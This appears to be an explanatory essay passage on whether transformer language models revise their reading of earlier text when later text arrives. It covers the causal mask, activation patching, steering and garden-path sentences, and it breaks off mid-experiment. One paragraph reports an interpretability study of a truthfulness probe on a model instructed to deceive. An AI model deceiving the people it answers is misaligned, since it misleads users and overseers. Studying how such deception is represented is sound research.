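# Do language models reinterpret earlier content in light of later context?

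## What would it mean for a language model to reinterpret something it has already read?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the model receives the conversation so far and writes the next reply one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next token, including its own earlier replies. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply.

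Models read in order, and later text can change what earlier text meant. Suppose a user writes: "Anna is leaving on Friday and everyone on the third floor will miss her. Help me plan something small." The model suggests a farewell lunch at the office and a card for her colleagues to sign. The user's next message reads: "The surgeon is happy with Anna's new hip, so the ward is letting her go home." The wording of the first message hasn't changed, but it now means that Anna is leaving hospital rather than a job, and that the third floor is a ward. The "something small" should now suit someone on crutches.

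It seems natural to want the model to reinterpret the first message. But the word could stand for any of four events:

1. The stored states change. As it reads, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, the token's internal state. The numbers for "leaving" might be different after the second message from what they were before it.
2. Later states encode a new reading. The numbers for "leaving" stay put, but the numbers for tokens further on carry the information that Anna is a patient.
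3. The answers change. If the user asks where Anna will sleep on Thursday, the model answers that she will sleep in hospital.
4. The model writes that it has changed its reading, for instance with "I had taken this for a job, sorry."

One of these can occur without another. A model can apologise for its mistake and, two lines later, still suggest that the colleagues sign the card. It can get Thursday night right without saying it was wrong before. Its internal states might represent the fact that Anna is a patient while its answers don't use it. An apology in a transcript is therefore poor evidence about the model's internal states, and even a direct finding about those states only partly shows how it will answer.

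### Why the stored states stay as they are

We can rule out the first of the four events without an experiment, by reasoning from some details of how the models work.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, and models differ in how they do this. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. GPT-2 small, the running example in Pakniyat's *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics* (2026), has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, and current models are far larger.

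In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens' states into a token's state, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. In the original design, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the feed-forward network works on each position separately, so only attention passes information from one token to another.

For attention, the layer derives three further lists of numbers from every token's state: a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) glosses them in plain words. The query stands for the information that would be useful to the token, the key for the information it has on offer, and the value for the content it contributes. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in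 those proportions:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax function turns a row of scores into weights by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row.

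$M$ is the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For the token at position $t$, it adds 0 to the score of every position up to $t$ and $-\infty$ to the score of every position after it. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, a later token gets no weight, however well its key matches. Suppose the second token of a four-token text has scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5. Without the mask, the third and fourth tokens would together get about 98% of the weight. The mask reduces their weight to zero, so the first two tokens get half each.

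The mask is a design choice. Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation, and the half that processed the source sentence had no mask, so every word there could use information from every other word. Models that only continue text use the mask because they learn by predicting each next token, and without it they could copy the answer from the input.

It follows that the state at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. Before the first layer, the state depends on the token itself and its position. In the first layer, attention mixes in the states at positions 1 to $t$ and nothing else, and the feed-forward network adds no information from elsewhere. So after one layer the state still depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. The second layer starts from states for which this already holds, the same step applies again, and so on to the top of the stack. Pakniyat proves the result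 in full. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then for every layer and every $t \le n$

$$h_t^{(\ell)}(x_1,\dots,x_n,x_{n+1})=h_t^{(\ell)}(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Adding a token at the end doesn't change the states of the tokens before it. Chatbots use this to save computation by storing the keys and values of all past tokens and appending one more set for each new token "without altering existing entries", as Pakniyat puts it. Discarding the store and rerunning the model over the whole conversation would produce the same states, because the mask applies there too. If the user pastes the first message in again, the copy gets its own states and the original's don't change.

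Two cases look like exceptions. When a conversation outgrows the maximum context length, the system may drop the oldest tokens. If the model then recomputes the states of the remaining tokens, they will differ because earlier text is gone, not because of anything that came later. The other case is a family of designs that keep no separate entry for each token. In the version that *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) describes, the model compresses the past into a running sum, and each new token adds a term to it. The stored memory changes as the model reads, but the terms already in the sum stay the same, and the output at each position still depends only on that position and earlier ones.

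Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, looked at the same fact in a running model. They assembled 4,090 pairs of sentences that begin alike and then settle an ambiguous word in different ways: "this key" goes on either to a door that it cannot open or to new possibilities that it opens. In Google's Gemma models, the state of the ambiguous word was nearly identical across the two versions at every layer. That could hardly have come out otherwise, given the proof. The second half of the test is more informative. When the researchers switched off the mask for the ambiguous word and let it attend to the whole sentence, its two states moved clearly apart, most of all in roughly layers 11 to 22. So the models' weights are able to separate the two meanings at that position, and under normal running the mask keeps the necessary information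 out. (The models had not learned to work without a mask, so the test is about what the weights can compute, which may differ from what they ordinarily do.)

The mask leaves later tokens free to use the old states in new ways. The key and value of "leaving" are fixed, but the query of a token after the surgeon's message comes from a state that already includes information about the surgeon. That query can give "leaving" a different weight, and the layers above can combine the same old value with different information. Zeng and colleagues locate the revision in these later tokens. The suggestion of an office lunch also remains in the context, with states that the model computed under the wrong reading, and later tokens can draw on those just as easily. The architecture therefore allows later states to carry a new reading, the answers to change, and the model to state that it has revised its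 reading, but it guarantees none of these, so experiments are needed to find out whether they happen.

### What does not count

A language model reinterprets something it has read when later content changes the meaning that the model's further processing gives to the earlier content. Three other things can produce much the same transcript.

A model can appear to reinterpret the first message when it is only following the latest one. Even if it ignored everything before the mention of the surgeon, it could still suggest flowers and a lift home, and it would look as if it had understood. A better test is to ask about something that only the first message mentions, such as who the people on the third floor are. To answer "the other patients and the nurses", the model has to use the first message and interpret it in the new sense. If the user had written "plan a homecoming from hospital instead",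 a good plan would show little more than that the model had followed the new instruction.

A model's answers may also drift towards whatever the conversation has recently been about. One test for this is to replace the second message with one that uses similar vocabulary but has no bearing on Anna: "My neighbour got a new hip last month, and the ward let him go home after two days." A careful reader would still place Anna at the office. If the model now places her on a ward, hospital vocabulary alone was enough to change its answer, and its success with the real message is only weak evidence that it reinterpreted the first one.

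The third lookalike is reading new text in light of old text, which a left-to-right model does routinely. If the user adds "she can't manage stairs yet", the model needs the earlier messages to work out who "she" is, but it has nothing to revise. Changing the order of the messages helps separate this ability from reinterpretation. If the surgeon's message comes first and the request for help second, the model has already read about the ward when it computes its state for "leaving". A model that explains the third floor correctly in this order but not in the original one can follow the story but fails to revise its reading of it. If it fails in both orders, the problem is something other than revision.

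All of this assumes that the model first took the wrong reading. In the example, the office lunch is good evidence that it did. Many test items offer no such evidence, and a model that had left the question open would only be filling a gap rather than reinterpreting anything. The tests also can't settle whether a model that passes all of them understands the message or matches patterns very well.

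### People after a plot twist

Zadbood, Nastase and colleagues (2022) made a closely related comparison of the two orders in people. In *Neural representations of naturalistic events are updated*, they showed an hour-long cut of *The Sixth Sense* to volunteers in a brain scanner. The film follows a psychologist who treats a boy who sees ghosts, and the last scene reveals that the psychologist has been a ghost himself. Nineteen people saw the film with the twist at the end, 18 learned the secret near the start, and 20 saw a version without the twist. All of them then described 18 scenes from memory while still in the scanner.

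Raters scored the descriptions from 1 (he is purely a living doctor) to 5 (purely a ghost). People who learned the twist at the end averaged 3.16, compared with 1.65 for those who never learned it and 2.72 for those who knew it from the start. The researchers also analyzed brain activity, concentrating on seven scenes that the twist affects most and on the default mode network, a set of regions involved in remembering and in following stories. The twist group's activity patterns resembled those of the group that never learned the twist while people watched, but during recall, in parts of the network, they resembled those of the group that knew it from the start.

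The revision was incomplete, though. A stricter test checked whether recall in the twist group looked more like the informed group's viewing than like the twist group's own viewing. That effect was weak and was not significant after statistical correction. When recalling a scene, many participants described what they had first thought and then what they now knew. The study also used only one film, which had a supernatural twist.

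The scanner recorded activity during recall, so the study cannot tell a rewritten memory from an old memory that people now interpret differently. Zadbood and colleagues say that updating a memory need not erase what was there. In terms of Anna and the ward, their results bear on later states and on answers. Whether the stored record changes in people is still an open question, but in an ordinary transformer it cannot change, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the states of earlier ones.

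### Reading states and replacing them

A model's answers and apologies are visible in the transcript, but to find out whether its later states encode a new reading, researchers have to examine its internal activations. They mostly use two methods to do this.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information out of a model's internal states. For the example, researchers would collect the states from many similar stories, label each one "patient" or "employee", and test whether the probe labels new stories correctly. If it does, the information is present in the states, but the model may never use it. Barez and colleagues point out that a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

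Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal states. Researchers run the model on one text, save some of its internal states, and substitute them for the corresponding states while the model runs on a different text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists the names causal tracing and interchange intervention for this procedure. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If substituting a state saved from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris", that state carried the information that changed the answer.

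Information can be present in a model's internal states without having much effect on its answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's internal states into thousands of components. They deleted small groups of these components while the model, under an instruction to deceive, judged statements true or false. Deleting components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the judgements. Deleting components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting a random selection flipped 1%. Most of the components that the probe relied on most were not among those that the model's answer was most sensitive to. The study covers one probe in one fairly small model, and the exact figures may not carry over to others.

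Researchers could test Anna's example by patching between the two versions of the second message. They would save the states that follow the surgeon's news, put them into the run where only the neighbour has a new hip, and ask the model who is on the third floor. If the answer changes from colleagues to patients, those states carried the new reading and the model used it. If the answer stays the same, the result is less conclusive, because models often hold the same information in several places and the patch may have replaced only one of them.

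## Can later words change how a model has read earlier ones?

Later words can't change the states a model has already computed, so any revision has to happen at later tokens. *ICA Lens* (2026), which splits a model's internal states into components that people can label, gives a small example. A sentence describes first a bank with counters and vaults, and then "a bank of earth holding the river in place". At the second "bank", the model's state contains components with labels such as *Financial* and *Investment*. When the model computes that state, it has read only about counters and vaults, and the state keeps its financial components even after the following words show that this bank is a riverside.

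If the model then answers that this bank is made of earth, the tokens after "bank" must have supplied the word's meaning. Zeng and colleagues call this process deferred semantic drift and spend most of their paper trying to detect it as it happens.

### What later tokens take from an ambiguous word

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 4,090 sentence pairs from dictionary definitions, and human annotators checked them. For instance, "After the loud and sudden bang" continues either literally, with fireworks, or figuratively, with a business that became an overnight success. The model's internal states over the shared opening must match, so any finding can only concern how the model uses those states when it processes the endings.

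Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, with separate queries, keys and values, and each of these parallel operations is an attention head. Zeng and colleagues isolated the part of a head's weighted sum that comes from the ambiguous word:

$$C_h^{(\ell)}(s\to t)=\alpha_h^{(\ell)}(t\to s)\,V_{s,h}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight that a later token $t$ gives to the ambiguous word $s$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $V$ is the value of $s$. The researchers call the product an "informational packet". For each sentence, they averaged the packets over all heads and all tokens of the ending. Then they measured the distance between the packets for literal and figurative endings at each layer. The distance was greatest in layers 10 to 22, roughly where the word's own states had separated when they switched off the mask.

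In the formula, $V$ depends only on the opening, so it is the same under both endings, and only the weight $\alpha$ can vary. A single head therefore passes the same list of numbers from "key" to both "door" and "possibilities", scaled up or down, and can't pass a different meaning to each. The content can differ only through the mix of heads. If one head's value for "key" is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), weights of 0.3 and 0.1 average out to (0.15, 0.05), and weights of 0.1 and 0.3 to (0.05, 0.15). The 16 heads in a layer allow many such mixes, but all of them combine the same 16 values.

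It is less clear whether the blend tracks meaning. Any change of wording in the ending will shift the attention weights, even if the ambiguous word keeps the same sense, as "key" does in endings about a key that doesn't fit the door and a key that fell down a drain. Zeng and colleagues report no comparison between two endings that share a sense, so we can't tell how much of the distance is due to a difference in sense.

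The researchers also tried to read the packets directly, by inserting one into a second copy of the model in place of a word and having that copy generate an explanation of it. The packet from one head in layer 12 produced a question about whether the key was literal or metaphorical, which fits the theory, but one from a head in layer 19 produced remarks on the meaning of life. For the word "anchor", they judged the explanations relevant for 6 of 16 heads in layer 9, 4 in layer 21 and none in layer 40. This is weak support for the idea that particular heads specialise in particular senses.

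The steering experiments are stronger evidence. From the unmasked runs, the researchers took the word's literal state $H_P$ and its figurative state $H_M$, and removed from the figurative state the part that points in the same direction as the literal one:

$$V_{\text{diff}}=H_M-\frac{H_M\cdot H_P}{\lVert H_P\rVert^2}\,H_P$$

The steering vector for a word was the average of this difference. During a normal run, they multiplied the vector by a number λ between −2 and +2, added it to the word's state in a middle layer, and let the model finish the sentence. After the opening "After much thought, she realized that the key", λ = −1 produced a key "made of tarnished brass", and λ = +1 produced "a fundamental change in perspective". Without steering, the model produced both literal and figurative endings. GPT-5 then sorted completions from across the dataset into these categories. The share of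 literal endings rose as λ became more negative, and figurative endings dominated when λ was positive.

Later tokens draw on the state of the ambiguous word, and that information affects what the model writes. But steering changes that state, which a natural ending cannot do. The model also wrote the ending itself, so it had no earlier reading to revise. A closer test would leave "key" unchanged, supply the ending, patch the information from "key" as it arrives at the later tokens, and check whether the model answers questions about the key differently.

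### What removing the mask can show

The unmasked test gave one token access to the whole sentence, at one layer at a time, in a model trained only with the mask on. Research on embeddings gives some idea of how much this matters. An embedding is a single list of numbers that summarises a text, for instance so that a search engine can compare it with others. *LLM2Vec* (2024) reports that switching off the mask throughout a model, with no further training, makes its embeddings worse in most cases. The model can then adapt to the change if it is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. *Causal2Vec* (2025) reports a similar loss in most models but not in Mistral-7B, probably because that model was originally trained in an unusual way.

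The test by Zeng and colleagues is milder because every other token keeps its ordinary state, so their finding that the weights can separate the senses is reasonably sound. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The distance between a word's masked and unmasked states within the same sentence grew steadily through the layers. Some of that distance must be information from the ending, but some may only be disturbance from attending to positions that the mask had always hidden. Because of this possible disturbance, a failure to separate the states would have told us very little.

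Zeng and colleagues also claim that the ordinary state of an ambiguous word holds its different meanings at once, and that later tokens can retrieve them. Their main evidence comes from the unmasked states, but these had access to the ending, and a state that has drawn on "door" will contain something about doors anyway. The unsteered completions support the claim better, because in them the model continued the same opening in both senses.

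### Models that read in both directions

Some transformers are trained from the start without a causal mask, and in these the states of earlier words do change as later words are added. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) studied BERT, an older Google model that reads whole sentences in both directions. They added one word of a sentence at a time, reran the model from scratch after each addition, and compared each word's states across the runs.

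Their simplest examples were 281 compounds such as "public service". In "This is the public", the last word looks like a complete noun, but adding "service" makes it describe another noun. They measured this change by cosine distance, which is 0 when two states point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. In BERT's last layer, the first noun's state moved by almost 0.41 when the second noun was added. In the control sentences, a word's state moved by an average of 0.34 when the next token was added. So most of the movement is the ordinary adjustment BERT makes to any new neighbour, and reinterpretation can account for only the rest.

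They also used garden-path sentences, whose later words rule out the reading that the earlier words suggest. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", the grant at first seems to be what the professor noticed. The researchers compared this with a version that has "that" after "noticed", which prevents the misreading. When BERT reached "the grant", its state for "noticed" was further from its final form than in the version with "that". One token after "gained", the difference had almost disappeared. At that step, the state of the first verb moved by 0.15 on average, about three times the usual shift at that distance.

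The revisions also affected the output. The researchers used a similar two-way model to build a parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Large shifts in the internal scores coincided with changed links, with a correlation between 0.86 and 0.99. The parser derives its links directly from those scores, which makes the high correlation less impressive.

Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, tracked the states of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, through garden-path sentences. They recovered information about the ambiguity from the states of ordinary words as well as from the special token that represents the whole sentence.

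However, BERT recomputes everything when it receives more words, so the "shift" is a difference between two runs rather than the model revising a stored reading. BERT was also trained on complete sentences, so fragments are unfamiliar to it. The ambiguities in the study resolve within three or four words. Madureira and colleagues point out that a clean comparison would need the same architecture trained once with the mask and once without.

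A masked model can be made to edit its stored states, but this requires an extra procedure that isn't part of an ordinary run. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes one that calculates how the stored states would have to change to make a text more probable, then adjusts them in that direction without changing the model's weights. This improved the predictions of GPT-2 and another early model on two standard text datasets.

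### How later tokens find the right information

With the store fixed, a masked model depends on later tokens retrieving the right things from it. The most detailed account of how they do so comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, who studied short stories in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and a question follows about what Carla believes her container holds. When the model reads the story it has no information about which question will come. The researchers propose that it proceeds like this:

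1. The state of each character, container and drink carries a marker for whether it came first or second.
2. The state of each drink also collects the markers of the character and container that go with it, so "coffee" is tied to the second character and the second container.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, copies of their markers reach the final token. Attention matches these copies with the ones stored at "coffee" and returns that drink's own marker, "second drink".
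4. Another lookup uses this marker to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this kind of lookup a lookback. They compare it to a pointer, which in a computer program holds the address of a piece of data instead of the data itself.

Their best evidence is a patching experiment. They ran the model on another story in which Carla acts first and the drinks are new, so that the right answer is "tea". Then they copied the state of the final token from that run into the run on the original story. With a state from after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 test cases. With a state from layers 34 to 52, it became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. That is hard to explain unless the state in those layers held something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. The researchers used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so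 their account doesn't cover how retrieval fails.

One variation, which comes closer to revision, adds a sentence after the story stating that Bob can observe Carla's actions. This changes the correct answer about what Bob believes is in Carla's container from "unknown" to "coffee". The words about Carla and the coffee are unchanged, but they now bear on what Bob believes. Patching the added sentence's states changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the states of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone but the two together did, as one would expect if one set of states held an address and the other a matching pointer. The later sentence therefore changes an answer about an earlier event without changing the story's states. But it only fills in something the story left open, so the model had no mistaken reading to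 correct. The researchers also can't say exactly what information this lookup returns.

Lookup by position works well with two characters and worse with many. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of statements like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". In the middle of a list of 20, position explained only about a fifth of the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B. The models also used two other methods, and the mask helps explain why they need both. One method searches for the statement that contains the word in the question. That works for "What does Pete love?", since the state of "jam" can include the information that it belongs to Pete. It can't work for "Who loves jam?", because "Pete" comes before "jam" and its state contains nothing about jam. For such questions, the models first use "jam" to retrieve a direct pointer to "Pete", and then follow it.

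### When a token reads a word too early

A lookup can find the right word but return the wrong sense of it. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives an example from Google's Gemini in September 2024. The user wrote that John was going fishing and had walked to the bank, and asked whether there was water there. Gemini said yes, since rivers have banks. The user then said that John had no cash and asked whether he could use an ATM at this bank. Gemini replied that most banks have ATMs.

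Their explanation depends on the order of the layers. At each layer, a token can use other tokens' states only as they were after the previous layer. The sense of "bank" takes several layers to settle, as attention brings in the information about fishing. The question's tokens pass through the same layers and use the state of "bank" as it develops. Suppose they take in most of this information around layer 12, but the river sense isn't settled until layer 25. The answer is then formed from an unsettled "bank", before the correct sense is available. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, where the result depends on which of two parallel processes finishes first.

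To test the idea, the researchers gave Gemma-2-9B a cue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), a sentence with an ambiguous word ("I see a bank") and two yes-or-no questions, one for each sense of the word. The model had to get both right, so guessing would score 25%. It almost always did until the researchers mixed in random sentences from Wikipedia. Its score was 50% with three of these sentences in the arrangement they chose for close study. In another test, the prompt renamed capital cities and then asked about them, and accuracy fell to 49% with a single unrelated sentence.

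Two findings suggest that the model stops taking in context about halfway through its layers. Blocking attention to the cue, five layers at a time, reduced accuracy only when the blocked layers were in the lower half of the network. From about layer 20 of roughly 40, the state of the final token indicated which answer the model would give.

The researchers also had the model describe its own states for the ambiguous word. In a context about ribbons, it described the state of "bow" as a bow and arrow at layer 6 and as a decorative knot at layer 8. The unrelated sentences pushed this change to later layers, as the race account predicts. But for some of the questions the model got wrong, the right sense didn't appear at any layer. Those errors look like failures to use the cue, which a change in timing wouldn't fix.

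The researchers then took the state of the ambiguous word from the upper half of the network and inserted it into the lower half of the same run, so that the model could use the settled sense earlier when processing the question. Accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points, but they tried about 120 combinations of layers for every pair of questions and counted a success if any of them worked. No single combination came close to that gain. Random noise helped very little, even with more tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The control is not a perfect match, though, because the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the state, and swapping in a different layer probably changes the state far more. Accuracy rose about as much when the researchers held the inserted state constant through the layers in between, so extra processing doesn't explain the gain either. Patching gave similar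 gains in Llama-2-13B, but Lepori and colleagues say the method isn't practical yet, because one has to know in advance which word and which layers to patch.

In this word-sense test the cue comes before "bank", so the model only has to read the word in light of earlier text, without revising anything, and it sometimes reads too soon. The problem should be harder if the mention of fishing came after "bank", because the state of "bank" could then not include it at any layer. The tokens of the later sentence would have to combine "bank" with fishing, and the question's tokens would have to read the result from them in a later layer. This follows from the architecture, but the study didn't test it.

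Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, extend the argument to any situation that keeps changing. If each update depends on the one before, it has to be computed in a higher layer, and the model eventually runs out of layers. They acknowledge that models can sometimes learn a shortcut that combines many updates in one step. They also saw Gemini 2.5 Flash make a version of the bank mistake in 2025, but say that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to it. The example therefore shows a limit of the design but is little evidence of how often current models fail.

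A model can get around the limit by writing its conclusion down, since a written token enters again at the bottom layer. Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for something as automatic as choosing the sense of a word, and they prefer designs that feed deep states back into shallow layers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) pursues such a design. It supports the approach partly with an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) on questions that take two steps to answer. When a model completed the first step in too late a layer to finish the second, moving the late state back to an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

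## Does a misreading stay behind after a sentence has corrected it?

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a standard garden-path sentence. Up to "deer", most people read it as saying that the man hunted the deer. But the next word, "ran", needs a subject, and "the deer" is the only candidate. So the man was hunting something the sentence doesn't name, and the deer ran into the woods. A comma after "hunted" would prevent the misreading.

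To correct the mistake, a reader has to make "the deer" the subject of "ran" and also stop treating it as the object of "hunted". Readers are unlikely to miss the first step, because the sentence is ungrammatical if "ran" has no subject. But they can take that step and still believe that the man hunted the deer.

In a language model, the state for "deer" doesn't change when the model reads "ran". Later tokens can draw on that state or on the newer states of "ran into the woods", and the architecture doesn't determine which has more influence on what the model writes next.

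### What people keep of the first reading

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, had students read sentences like this one and then answer "Did the man hunt the deer?" In the comparison sentences, the man hunted something else, as in "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods". When the words appeared one at a time, students wrongly answered yes after 47.6% of the garden-path sentences and 26.2% of the comparison sentences. Another group, who read whole sentences at their own pace, wrongly answered yes after 36.1% and 13.5%. The students were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

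In a further experiment, participants correctly answered about 90% of questions about the main clause, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", so they had not simply failed to understand the sentence. Many of them had understood the deer as the subject of "ran" but had also kept it as the object of "hunted".

However, readers could reasonably guess that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer, and the sentence doesn't rule it out. To measure the effect of guessing, Christianson and colleagues reversed the clauses ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), which invites the same guess without the misreading. Wrong answers fell only from 62.1% to 49.2%. They then tested verbs like "dress" and "wash", which mean dressing or washing oneself when they have no object. A reader who fully corrects a misreading of "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" has to conclude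 that Anna dressed herself. After longer sentences of this type, readers still answered that Anna dressed the baby 65.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the clauses were reversed. Guessing explains much of the deer result, but it can't explain this gap.

Readers were also more likely to keep the misreading when they had held it for longer. After "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor", readers said in 50.8% of answers that Harry had chewed the steak. The figure was 73.3% when the wording was "the steak that was brown and juicy", which names the steak earlier.

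Psychologists disagree about why misreadings linger. Christianson and colleagues think that readers stop repairing a sentence once their understanding is "good enough". Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) think that readers do build the correct structure, but that the old structure stays in memory and competes with it. The four Czech experiments that Ceháková and Chromý (2023) report in *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations* suggest that no single account explains all the results. Most participants ended up with a coherent and correct reading, some held several incompatible readings, and some had no coherent reading. The review *Good enough processing* describes a study in which garden-path sentences produced more errors of every kind, including ones unrelated to the first reading, so some wrong answers may occur only because the sentence is hard.

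Asking about the sentence may also bring the old reading back. Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006), in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, avoided this by using priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just come across. Participants read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". In the first of three experiments, 33.6% of the completions gave the verb an object, compared with 29.1% after a version with a comma. The difference is small, but it suggests that the discarded reading still influenced people's completions. These figures come from Ding (2026), who applies the same idea to models in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*.

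### Do models fall for the first reading?

A misreading can linger only if the model first leaned towards it. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for such a leaning in two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. One of their sentence openings was "After the politician signed the bill". A comma would naturally follow if the bill is what the politician signed, and "was" if the bill starts a new clause. Pythia-70m favoured the comma.

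The researchers then split the model's internal states into components and labelled the ones that affected this preference. Some responded to objects, others to subjects or to the ends of clauses. Turning the subject components up, switching the object components off and moving the end of the clause reversed the preference, while doing the same to random components changed nothing. When the researchers left the model alone, components for both readings were active together. Pythia-70m therefore leaned towards the wrong reading without ruling out the right one. (The chosen components reproduced the model's overall preference only roughly, so others must matter too.)

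Keeping both readings available might explain an older puzzle, which is that garden paths trouble models much less than they trouble people. Researchers measure a model's difficulty with a word by its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the word, expressed in bits. In the benchmark data in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026), people took more than 300 milliseconds longer to read three words of a garden-path sentence than to read the same words in a clear one. GPT-2's surprisal rose by about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit adds roughly 2 milliseconds to reading time, so GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

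A model that considers several readings averages over them:

$$P(w_{i+1}\mid w_{1:i})=\sum_{s\in S}P(w_{i+1}\mid s,w_{1:i})\,P(s\mid w_{1:i})$$

Here $w_{1:i}$ are the words so far, $w_{i+1}$ is the next word, and $S$ is the set of grammatical structures those words could have. Suppose the wrong reading has a probability of 90% and "ran" has a 0.1% chance of coming next under it, while the right reading has a probability of 10% and "ran" has a 20% chance under it. The weighted average puts the probability of "ran" at about 2.1%, a surprisal of 5.6 bits. For a reader who had dropped the right reading, the probability would be 0.1%, or 10 bits. So if people keep fewer readings in mind than models do, they should be more surprised by words like "ran".

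Researchers can't directly set how many readings a model like GPT-2 considers, so Timkey and colleagues trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit grammatical structures as they go, and let them keep between 1 and 1,000 structures at a time. Keeping between 2 and 10 produced larger garden-path effects than keeping hundreds. Keeping only one produced the smallest effects, because the models then parsed the clear sentences badly too. But the predicted delays were still far too short, even when the researchers deleted every structure that fitted the correct reading. With only the wrong reading left, the models still gave the disambiguating word too much probability.

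Timkey and colleagues conclude that predictability alone can't account for the human delay, and that people probably reanalyze the sentence in a separate step. In an earlier eye-tracking study, surprisal accounted for the garden-path effect when readers kept going, but greatly underestimated how often they went back to reread. However, Ding cites a counterexample to the broader claim, in which Yoshida and colleagues (2026) close the gap with suitably trained models. The experiment with grammars also provides little direct evidence about how transformers handle the correction.

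Models do give humanlike answers to questions about these sentences. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) put the same questions to people and models. People answered questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" correctly 37.0% of the time, averaged over garden-path sentences and versions with the clauses reversed. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which current models have long surpassed, was right 78% of the time. The scores aren't directly comparable, because people saw each word for 400 milliseconds while the models had access to the whole sentence.

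Both people and models did worse on garden-path sentences than on the same sentences with the clauses reversed, and worse when the noun was a plausible object of the verb. Clause order made the most difference with verbs like "wash". The models also struggled to split garden-path sentences into two simple ones, though most of them did this correctly more than 90% of the time when the clauses were reversed. Given the sentence "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 drew a boy washing a dog. Letting the language models reason in writing before they answered made no significant difference. But Amouyal and colleagues counted "yes" as wrong even for "hunted", where they say the accurate answer is "not necessarily", so some of the errors are reasonable guesses.

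### What a garden path does to the next sentence

Ding's experiments follow van Gompel and colleagues in looking at what comes after the garden path. They cover 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each model reads one sentence, the prime, and then a fragment about something else. The main comparison uses four versions of the prime, which all begin with "While the man" and end with "ran into the woods". They differ only in the middle:

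| | Without a comma | With a comma |
|---|---|---|
| The verb can take an object | … hunted the deer … | … hunted, the deer … |
| The verb can't take an object | … slept the deer … | … slept, the deer … |

Only the version at top left leads the reader into the misreading. After each prime, Ding measured how strongly the model preferred to make a new noun the object of a new verb:

$$L=\ln P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,})-\ln P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

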